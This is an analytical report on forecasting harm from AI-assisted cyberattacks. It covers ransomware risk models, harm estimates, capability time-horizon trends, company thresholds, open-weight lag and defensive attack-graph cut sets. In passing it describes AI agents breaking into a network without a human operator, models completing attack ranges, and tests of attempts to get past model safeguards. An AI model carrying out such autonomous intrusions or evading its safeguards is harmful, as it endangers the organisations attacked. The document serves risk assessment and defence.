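Suppose, for example, that the baseline puts the most likely number of gangs at 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The model's formula for the average gives (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. A simulated expert who also thinks 10 is most likely, but sets the limits at 5 and 15, gets an average of 10. Expected harm falls by about a quarter even though the most likely number of gangs has not changed.

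The summary of Murray and colleagues' paper lists Execution (running code), Impact (encrypting files or causing other damage), and Initial Access (getting in) as the three tactics with the most uplift. The detailed results add Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement (moving between machines). The pattern varied widely between scenarios, and in some of them AI reduced the estimated chance of getting in.

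The researchers divided the credit among steps by comparing the logarithms of the improvements, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. This method gives running code 41% of the improvement from late-2025 AI and encrypting files 6%, using the most likely values in the table above. The researchers' own shares differ because they used averages.

The four factors in the harm formula varied in importance across scenarios. AI increased the number of attacks in some scenarios and their success rate or damage in others, so a forecaster who tracked only the chain success rate would miss much of the estimated increase in harm. AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

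The researchers consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first, and do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. Ratios avoid one kind of error that affects dollar amounts. If an analyst overestimates the number of gangs by the same factor both with and without AI, dividing one total by the other cancels the error, but an error in the estimated effect of AI remains.

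### How shared errors grow

If every step estimate in the nine-step ransomware chain is 10% too high, the estimated chain success rate will be 2.4 times too high (1.1⁹). In a 32-step chain, the same error would make it 21 times too high.

Independent errors distort the result less than correlated ones, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. In the ransomware table, the chain succeeds 0.1% of the time if all nine steps are at their low values and 43% of the time if all are at their high values, which is almost 400 times as often. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation with logarithms gives a 90% range whose top is only about 12 times its bottom.

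Some errors are probably shared. If small companies have better security than the researchers assumed, most steps are harder than estimated in the table. The simulated experts also all use the same AI model, so giving them different job descriptions may not make their opinions independent.

Simulated and human experts can give similar estimates for individual steps and still differ widely on total harm, because small disagreements can build up in the same way across the whole harm formula. If the simulated experts' estimates were 6% below the human experts' for each of the five steps, and half as high for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage, their estimate of total harm would be about one-eleventh of the human experts' estimate.

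Murray and colleagues combined the estimates with Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, a computer picks one expert, draws a random value from each of that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Suppose one expert thinks each of nine steps works 60% of the time and another thinks 85%. Multiplying each expert's estimates separately and then averaging the results gives a 12% chance that the whole chain succeeds, while averaging the two estimates at each step before multiplying gives 5.5%.

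This method preserves the link between each expert's estimates, but it can't correct an error that all the experts make. The resulting ranges are very wide. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90% range for the chain's success rate was 0.4% to 15%, and the range for yearly harm was $9 million to $1.7 billion.

### Asking for the total instead

Errors in step estimates can grow when the estimates are multiplied, so one alternative is to describe a new AI model to experts and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then consider everything they know, including how criminals and defenders might react. Agreement on narrow questions about individual steps may also be misleading if the experts would disagree with how the risk model combines the answers.

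SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining different attacks. They also point to older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. A total alone would not show which step AI had changed, so it would be less useful for deciding what to protect. They concede that combining the narrow answers might cancel any gain in accuracy. They have not yet compared the two methods and would like to use both.

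A comparison would need real outcomes, which are scarce. Even for known attacks, estimates can differ widely. One source the researchers consulted put the average ransom payment across companies of all sizes at about $550,000, and another put it at about $2.7 million.

### Weak targets and changing behavior

Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded, as the product rule requires. But much of the baseline comes from separate statistics about companies in general, such as surveys of how many keep offline backups. If the companies that attackers get into have weaker security than average, the later steps are easier there than at the average company, and the product is too low.

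The researchers argue that linking the estimates to benchmark scores captures some of the dependence between steps. An AI system that can solve harder tasks may help with several steps at once. The model accounts for this, but not for the fact that some companies are weak at every step.

The model also treats the four factors in the harm formula as independent. If AI doubled the chain success rate, each attempt would earn twice as much on average, and more gangs might join in. If the number of gangs also doubled, harm would rise by a factor of four instead of two. Heavy losses might also persuade companies to patch faster or governments to intervene. SaferAI's researchers accept that their models don't capture these effects. Linking the factors would require more estimates from experts, and poor estimates could make the result worse.

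For now, the models hold defenses fixed, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. To account for safeguards, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker can get past them. If only one attacker in four could, the extra harm from AI would fall by about three-quarters.

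Expected harm also doesn't show how damage is spread over time. A steady loss of $100 million a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but a government might plan very differently for them. The researchers think they should model rare disasters separately because experts find it hard to include them in an ordinary range.

### From company thresholds to dollars

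OpenAI defines dangerous levels of cyber capability by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines them by additional harm. Anterola and colleagues tried to put such definitions on one scale by converting them into expected yearly harm. Like the SaferAI team, they multiply the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage, and they break the probability of success into phases.

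They also propose an OR formula for initial access, because an attacker may get in through either phishing or a software flaw. SaferAI's ransomware scenario includes only the software flaw, which works 60% of the time. If phishing independently worked 30% of the time (an invented number), the chance of getting in would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%, and the chain success rate would rise from 6.4% to 7.7%.

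For their main estimate, Anterola and colleagues started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that total among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated how many extra attempts people would make with an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, how often those attempts would work, and how much damage they would do. The table groups the results by type of attack.

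| Type of attack | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Invoice fraud and ransomware against smaller companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Zero-day chains and supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | Less than $0.1 billion |
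| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The calculation for ransomware against large companies begins with 50,000 attempts a year. AI adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts. Of these, 60% succeed, which is the rate at which the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completes The Last Ones. Each success causes $4 million of damage, so the added damage is $12 billion a year.

That range had no active defenders, so 60% is probably much too high for real companies. Anterola and colleagues' phase-by-phase calculation gives 8.4%. They treat the two as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. But the phase numbers come from SaferAI's baseline for human gangs without AI, so the two should differ. Leaving out initial access, which the range doesn't test, raises the 8.4% to about 14%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

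Using 8.4% instead of 60% for attacks on large companies would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. The change is fairly small because most of the total has little to do with long intrusion chains. A model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion in this calculation, almost all of it from phishing, common malware, invoice fraud and ransomware against smaller companies.

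Most of the numbers are the researchers' own assumptions, including how the $500 billion divides among the attacks, how many attempts AI adds, and nearly all the success rates. For zero-day chains against well-protected organizations, they assumed that only 1% of the extra attempts would work, because they expected AI to draw in less skilled attackers who mostly fail. This gives $0.06 billion. At the 20% rate they assumed for existing attackers, it would be $1.25 billion. They also chose the 1% before OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had built a browser exploit chain by itself.

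The researchers also chose the multipliers for different ways of releasing a model. Open weights double the harm of public access, while limiting access to vetted users cuts it by at least 91%. Public access adds an estimated $67.9 billion in harm, so safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion. The researchers present this as a target for auditors to test and do not claim that any company's safeguards achieve it.

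The $1 billion reference comes from a California law, which applies it to a single incident. The estimated total is the sum of many smaller attacks over a year, so exceeding $1 billion does not mean that one AI-assisted attack would meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The total for public access stays above $1 billion across the range of estimates for global cybercrime. At the lowest estimate, $100 billion, the total is $13.6 billion.

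The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. If that help offset half of the added harm from the first two types of attack in the table, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Anterola and colleagues warn that adding the types together ignores connections between them, such as how logins stolen through phishing can lead to ransomware. They suggest that a better model would represent these connections with an attack tree or a similar graph.

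### A Bayesian network for phishing

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley argue that many company thresholds rely too heavily on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. They recommend Bayesian networks, which earlier researchers had used for attack graphs. Their network would model AI capabilities, attackers' behavior and the resulting harm, and analysts would update it as evidence arrives.

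Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. AI can make phishing messages more convincing, tailor them to the recipient, automate campaigns, and increase the number of messages. It can also help defenders block them. The researchers turn these effects into variables that analysts can measure separately and combine into an estimate of risk.

An invented example shows why AI's effect on defense matters. Suppose that without AI, attackers send one million messages, filters let 20% through, and 2% of those get a click, for a total of 4,000 clicks. If AI triples the number of messages and doubles the click rate, the total rises to 24,000. If AI also helps filters reduce the share they let through to 10%, the total is 12,000.

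Updating works as it does in a Bayesian attack graph. If analysts think click rates of 2% and 4% are equally likely, and then 4 of 100 people in a trial independently click, the probability that the true rate is 4% rises from 50% to 69%. Evidence from benchmarks or real incidents could update other parts of the network in the same way.

SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but with a simpler structure in which each step depends only on the step before it and a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues note that this is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not to answer some other questions, such as how success at one tactic changes the chance of success at another. A richer network could answer more of these questions but would need many more estimates. A variable that depends on five yes-or-no factors can require 32 probabilities, one for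 each combination, and the SaferAI experts already had to make 50 estimates per round for a single scenario.

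## How well trends and thresholds have predicted AI cyber capability

Estimating future harm from AI-assisted attacks requires forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. Researchers usually extend trends in test results. AI companies set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2026, the strongest models reached the levels of cyber capability in several published forecasts sooner than predicted, while the effect on real attacks was slower to appear and harder to measure.

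### Measuring cyber time horizons

AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking with its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks that each test a skill such as exploiting a weakness in a web application. The method works in four steps:

1. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
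2. Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time.
4. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. The curve gives a doubling time, the number of months in which the time horizon doubles.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. That threshold is stricter than the 50% METR often reports, but still low for a chain of several steps.

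The token limit keeps results comparable over the years but causes them to understate what newer models can do. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times that limit, and finds that recent models gain the most from having more tokens.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason before answering appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it does not appear to have published a doubling time that includes them.

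### Why the suite stopped working

To find an 80% time horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for a model's success rate to fall to 80%. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time and the sixth whenever AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

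Results on six tasks are also weak evidence about other tasks of the same length. If each task counts as one trial, six successes out of six are consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%.

By a rough calculation, the new models were well ahead of the trend. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview was completing eight-hour tasks within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out and success on six tasks doesn't prove an eight-hour horizon. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap of more than a year.

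### Other estimates of the trend

Several researchers have independently estimated doubling times. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes work from June 2025 that combined five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, that tested ten security professionals. The last column of the table is calculated from the doubling times.

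| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

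The two Lyptus estimates come from the same study and differ only in the starting date, so a forecaster who includes the slower early years will predict much slower progress than one who starts in 2024. The choice of models had less effect on AISI's February estimate, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model.

Small differences in the doubling time also lead to large differences in projected growth. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a security adviser who put AISI's estimate at four months instead of 4.7. A four-month doubling time means 64-fold growth over two years, compared with 34-fold for 4.7 months and eightfold for eight months.

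The studies' estimates of time horizons differ more. Peters estimated a time horizon of six minutes at a 50% success rate for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus estimated about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026. At the growth rate Peters found, that 30-fold increase would take about two years. Much of the difference probably comes from the test conditions, since Peters gave models one attempt at each task, while Lyptus gave them a budget of two million tokens. It is therefore risky to apply the trend from one study to a time horizon from another.

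### A jump or a continuation

Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June that the newest models' cyber capabilities followed a long-standing trend and "should not have come as a surprise" (*The AI Security Landscape*). Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other large AI developers support.

Part of Meserole's evidence was a forecast by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first fitted a straight line to the rise in models' ratings by release date on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. On older benchmarks, the method's predictions for the leading models were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

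The method predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, in January 2026. This was a little high, since Meserole reports that the leading models scored around 80% early that year. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted scores for that January on Cybench, the set of hacking-contest problems that SaferAI used in its risk models. They forecast 55% for simple agents and 66% for well-tuned ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% in late 2025, and Meserole reports that Mythos Preview had completed every task by April 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it ignored the gains from letting models do more computation on each problem.

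Meserole also cites the number of previously unknown flaws that AI systems found in successive projects: one in 2024, 15 in the spring of 2025 and about 20 that summer. These projects used different models, software and budgets, so the numbers show an upward trend but can't be used to calculate how fast it is rising.

General software skill may have stayed close to its trend while hacking skill rose above it. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. Steady gains at each step of an attack could also produce a sudden rise in completed attacks, as the product rule predicts. By December, the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, was using different language from Meserole's in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

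### Company thresholds

A threshold works as a conditional forecast: if a model can do certain things, it could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two such levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
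- It can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

A company can check these conditions mostly by testing the model. Google DeepMind's uplift level depends on additional harm, so checking it also requires estimating how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Companies also have to consider how much the model helps defenders, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

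OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. On September 1, less than seven months later, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's evidence included the perfect score on ExploitBench and the expert-led tests in which Astra built exploit chains for a browser and an operating system.

This evidence mainly concerns the first condition, which requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described expert-led tests on only two. The perfect score came from testing on known flaws, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the answers.

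Zero Energy provided better evidence for the second condition three months later. The models received only an objective, and the testers had planted no route to it. Constantin reports that AISI said the results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. What counts as "hardened" is still debatable, because nobody was responding to alerts on that network and the models started with more access than AISI had intended.

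Models with the same label can also differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra have the same rating, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time and at well under half the cost.

Threshold ratings are also hard to check against later harm, because a company changes what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra causes little harm, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been less dangerous than its rating implied.

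### Dated predictions and what happened

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. After the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI gave no date or probability for that expectation, so the size of the error is unknown. But professional testers who had seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail every attempt still underestimated the Astra models.

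Earlier, experts were right that AI agents were weak at long attacks, but the weakness did not last. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out full attack sequences without human guidance. Six months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published the longest series of forecasts. In January 2024, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Testing this prediction is difficult because it requires estimating how many attacks would have occurred without AI.

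NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, made more specific predictions, including that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and so increase attacks on unpatched systems. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in late 2026 fits this prediction well. Most of the automation that the NCSC describes is at the start of the intrusion chain, which also fits the prediction by Google's Charrier and colleagues that AI would speed up the early steps of attacks in 2026.

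The same assessment judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled people would need to stay involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human operator. This counts against the forecast only if the attack was "advanced," a term the NCSC did not define. Even then, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35% on the probability scale that UK government analysts use, so one such attack would not make the judgment unreasonable. But a reader who took "unlikely" to mean that preparing for automated attacks could wait until after 2027 would have prepared too late. The assessment also warned that technical surprise was likely.

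The agency's newest forecasts run to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two that it considers highly likely, meaning roughly 80% to 90%:

- Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure.
- China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their political goals.

A single attack could make the first forecast come true, even if AI made little difference to the attack's success. The forecast also became broader as others repeated it. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) refers to any AI-powered cyberattack on infrastructure, not only ransomware attacks. A forecast of the expected number of attacks, or of the share in which AI carried out several steps in a row, would be easier to score and more useful for modeling exploit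 chains.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer ban attackers or withdraw the model. Forecasters can therefore use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate roughly when a capability will be available to almost anyone, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches. It puts the current lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared overall capabilities, not only hacking. The table also includes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The lags in the third and last rows are calculated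 from release dates.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
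| Kimi K3 | Average steps on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 months |

Both models AISI tested did worse on the long attack than on short tasks. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks, but a forecaster would expect this result if small differences in reliability compound over a chain.

How far Kimi K3 trails the strongest closed models depends on the measure. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so, but the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. One completion in ten is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the three-month gap may be due in large part to luck.

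Kimi K3 was further behind on exploit development. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, but did not gain full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models.

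If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best open-weight model's time horizon is 36% to 55% as long as the best closed model's. If the same lag applied to the Astra models' performance on Zero Energy, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate can't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

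Open-weight models may lag closed ones by less for attackers than the measurements suggest. Evaluators tested the closed models with their safeguards off, while most attackers can reach only the protected versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Open-weight models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 each with DeepSeek, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus run. Actual costs vary with the company that hosts the model.

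### Capability and actual attacks

Attacks do not appear to have risen in step with AI capability in 2026. In the year to August 31, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen logins or deception. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

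Discovery of vulnerabilities had already surged. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

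Discovery of flaws can increase without a matching increase in exploitation. Many people who use AI to find flaws are defenders, who repair what they find. An attacker with a new flaw still needs a working exploit, a vulnerable target and a way through the rest of the network. Suppose criminals have enough skilled people for 200 intrusions a year and already know more flaws than they can use. Finding ten times as many flaws would not increase intrusions, but an agent that did half the skilled work on each intrusion could double the number.

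Patches can also help attackers, because each one reveals a flaw that some organizations will be slow to fix. The NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often used vulnerabilities that already had patches. A thousand patches in a month may therefore make neglected networks easier to attack, even as they make well-run ones safer.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The NCSC then reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and dated it to September, so the rise must have begun before officials said that exploitation had not caught up with discovery. Both statements can be true, since the new attacks mostly used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. But the timing also suggests that incident data can lag by weeks or months. The annual counts ended just before the rise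 began.

The NCSC has not published the number of AI-assisted attacks, so nobody can yet compare their growth with a doubling time. Forecasters who relied on time horizons alone would have expected the attacks too early, and probably expected them to be more sophisticated than they were, while those who waited for incident counts to rise would have had almost no warning.

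## How graph methods find the step to break

Defenders can work out which steps an attacker needs, even though they can't know exactly how fast AI will raise attackers' success rates. Graph methods search a map of possible attacks for a cut set, a set of steps whose removal leaves the attacker no complete path to the objective. The best cut set depends on what other paths exist, what each fix costs, and which steps the company can remove without disrupting its own operations.

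### When breaking one step is enough

Hutchins and colleagues claimed in 2011 that one mitigation breaks the kill chain, which is true if the attacker has only one path. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), which analyzes a game between an attacker and a defender on an attack graph, notes that every node on a lone path is a valid cut, so the defender can block whichever step is easiest.

The claim fails once the attacker has an alternative, as Hutchins and colleagues' own example shows. In it, one group attacks three times in seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery. In March, the group repackages the same exploit and delivers it differently. This gets it past the December defenses, but a mitigation at another stage stops it. By June, the defenders have mitigations at every stage from weaponization to command and control. One mitigation was enough to stop each attempt,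 but no one could have known in December which one would stop the next. The paper therefore recommends covering as many stages as possible.

### Cut sets

Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network in three ways, A, B and C. All three lead to the same step, S, taking over an administrator's account, which gives access to the customer database.

| Step | Success rate | Cost of removing it |
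|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 80% | $50,000 |
| Entry B | 50% | $40,000 |
| Entry C | 30% | $10,000 |
| Shared step S | 40% | $80,000 |

The attacker tries all three entries, which succeed or fail independently, and then tries S once. At least one entry works 93% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7), so the attacker reaches the database 0.93 × 0.4 = 37% of the time. The next table shows the attacker's chance after the defenders remove different steps.

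| Steps removed | Cost | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 37% |
| C, the cheapest | $10,000 | 36% |
| A, the likeliest to work | $50,000 | 26% |
| S, the shared step | $80,000 | 0% |
| A and B | $90,000 | 12% |
| A, B and C | $100,000 | 0% |

Removing the cheapest step barely lowers the risk, because the attacker still has the two better entries. Removing the step most likely to succeed lowers it more, but B and C remain. Defenders who fix the entries in order of success rate will have spent $90,000 after two fixes and still face a 12% risk. Spending $80,000 on S instead would have stopped every attack on the map.

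S alone is a cut set, and so are A, B and C together. Both are minimal, because putting back any one step reopens a path. A and S together form a cut set that isn't minimal, because S alone is enough. A larger cut set can cost less than a smaller one. If removing S cost $150,000 because employees depended on that account, removing A, B and C would be the better choice.

A cut set also depends on the map being complete. Suppose the map omits a fourth route that avoids S and works 10% of the time. Removing S then lowers the attacker's chance of success to 10% instead of zero. If AI raised that route's success rate to 40%, the attacker's chance after S was removed would be higher than the defenders had estimated before they paid to remove it.

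### Why the smallest cut set is hard to find

The same exploit can appear on many arrows in a graph, and blocking it removes all of them at once. This makes it much harder to choose which exploits to block. If defenders could remove each arrow separately, they could use standard minimum cut algorithms, which are fast even on large graphs.

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) showed that finding the smallest set of exploits to block is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. Each complete attack uses some set of exploits, and the defender needs the shortest list that includes at least one exploit from every attack. The problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Trying every combination of just 30 exploits would mean checking more than a billion. A single proposal is easy to check by deleting its exploits from the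 graph and seeing whether any attack remains.

Jha and colleagues therefore offer a greedy method. It picks the exploit that appears in the most attacks, removes those attacks, and repeats until none are left. This doesn't always find the smallest set of exploits to block. Suppose that, of six possible attacks, exploit X appears in attacks 1 to 3, Y in attacks 4 to 6, and Z in attacks 2 to 5. The greedy method picks Z first because it appears in four attacks, and then needs both X and Y to stop attacks 1 and 6, even though blocking X and Y alone would have stopped all six.

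If no exploit appears in more than d different attacks, the greedy set is guaranteed to be at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest one. This limit is about 2.1 in the example, where d is 4, and about 7.5 when d is 1,000. The guarantee can become very loose because a small graph can contain an enormous number of attacks. Jha and colleagues give an example in which each extra optional exploit doubles the number of sets of exploits that an attacker could use.

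A small network in the same paper shows why the choice of exploit matters. The attacker has four kinds of attack step, and blocking any one of three of them makes the goal unreachable. If the defender blocks only the fourth, the attacker can still reach the goal, but the network's intrusion detection system would flag every remaining attack. A defender who trusted the detection system might consider that a success, although the fourth step alone isn't a cut set.

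The defender then has to turn the list of exploits into a list of fixes. One fix, such as a new firewall rule, may block several exploits, so choosing the fewest fixes is another hitting set problem. Solving the two problems one after the other can miss the best answer, because three exploits that share a fix may be easier to block than two that don't.

### Choosing fixes on a limited budget

Many organizations can't afford a complete cut set, so they need the fixes that lower their risk most within their budget. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) gives an example with four possible security controls and a budget for two. An analyst can compare the six possible pairs by hand. With 200 controls and a budget for ten, there are about 22 quadrillion combinations. This problem is also NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

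Much recent work concerns Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes graphs with hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges. The nodes are accounts, computers and groups, and an edge means that an attacker who controls one node has a way to control another. The defender tries to separate ordinary accounts from Tier 0, the accounts and machines that control everything else.

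When the budget is too small to separate ordinary accounts from Tier 0 completely, researchers have tried several goals. One is to minimize the number of ordinary accounts that can reach Tier 0, and another is to make the attacker's shortest path as long as possible. A longer path gives less protection against attackers that rarely fail a step. If each step works 90% of the time, lengthening a path from four steps to eight cuts the attacker's chance of success from 66% to 43%. If an AI agent succeeds at 99% of steps, the same change cuts it only from 96% to 92%.

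Some edges are permissions that employees need, so the company can't remove them. Earlier models often assumed that the defender knew in advance which edges these were, but Ngo points out that an administrator would have to check each one by hand. In one of the thesis's models, the administrator reviews one complete attack path at a time and chooses an edge to remove. This continues until no paths remain or the administrator has done a set number of reviews. The software selects the paths to keep the expected number of reviews low.

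The graph also changes constantly. When a senior administrator signs in to an ordinary computer, for example, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to steal the login. Ngo found that the best decoy placement for a fixed graph worked poorly once the graph changed, and therefore looked for placements that work well across many snapshots of the same network.

It is often unclear how hard a fix will be to carry out until someone tries it. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives administrators several sets of fixes, and they pick the one that looks easiest to carry out. Each set either makes the attacker's goal unreachable or raises the minimum cost of reaching it to a chosen level. The model also tracks ordinary network connections, so it can show whether a fix would cut off a machine that employees need.

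### How much each step matters

On a single path, the chain success rate is the product of the step success rates, so reducing any one of them by a given proportion reduces the chain success rate by the same proportion. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, defenders who halved the success rate of any one of the nine steps, such as entering the network or encrypting files, would lower the chain success rate from 6.4% to 3.2%.

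The result is different when a defense lowers a step's success rate by a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting that rate from 90% to 80% lowers the success rate of the whole chain by a ninth, while cutting it from 20% to 10% lowers the chain's rate by half. Such a defense therefore helps most at the step where attackers succeed least often.

When defenders can achieve the same proportional cut at several steps, other considerations decide:

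- **Cost.** A cheaper fix leaves money for a second one.
- **Certainty.** A fix that certainly cuts a step's success rate by 40% is better on average than one that would cut it by 80% but has only a one-in-three chance of working.
- **Shared use.** If ransomware gangs and spies both need to move between machines, making that step harder reduces two kinds of harm.

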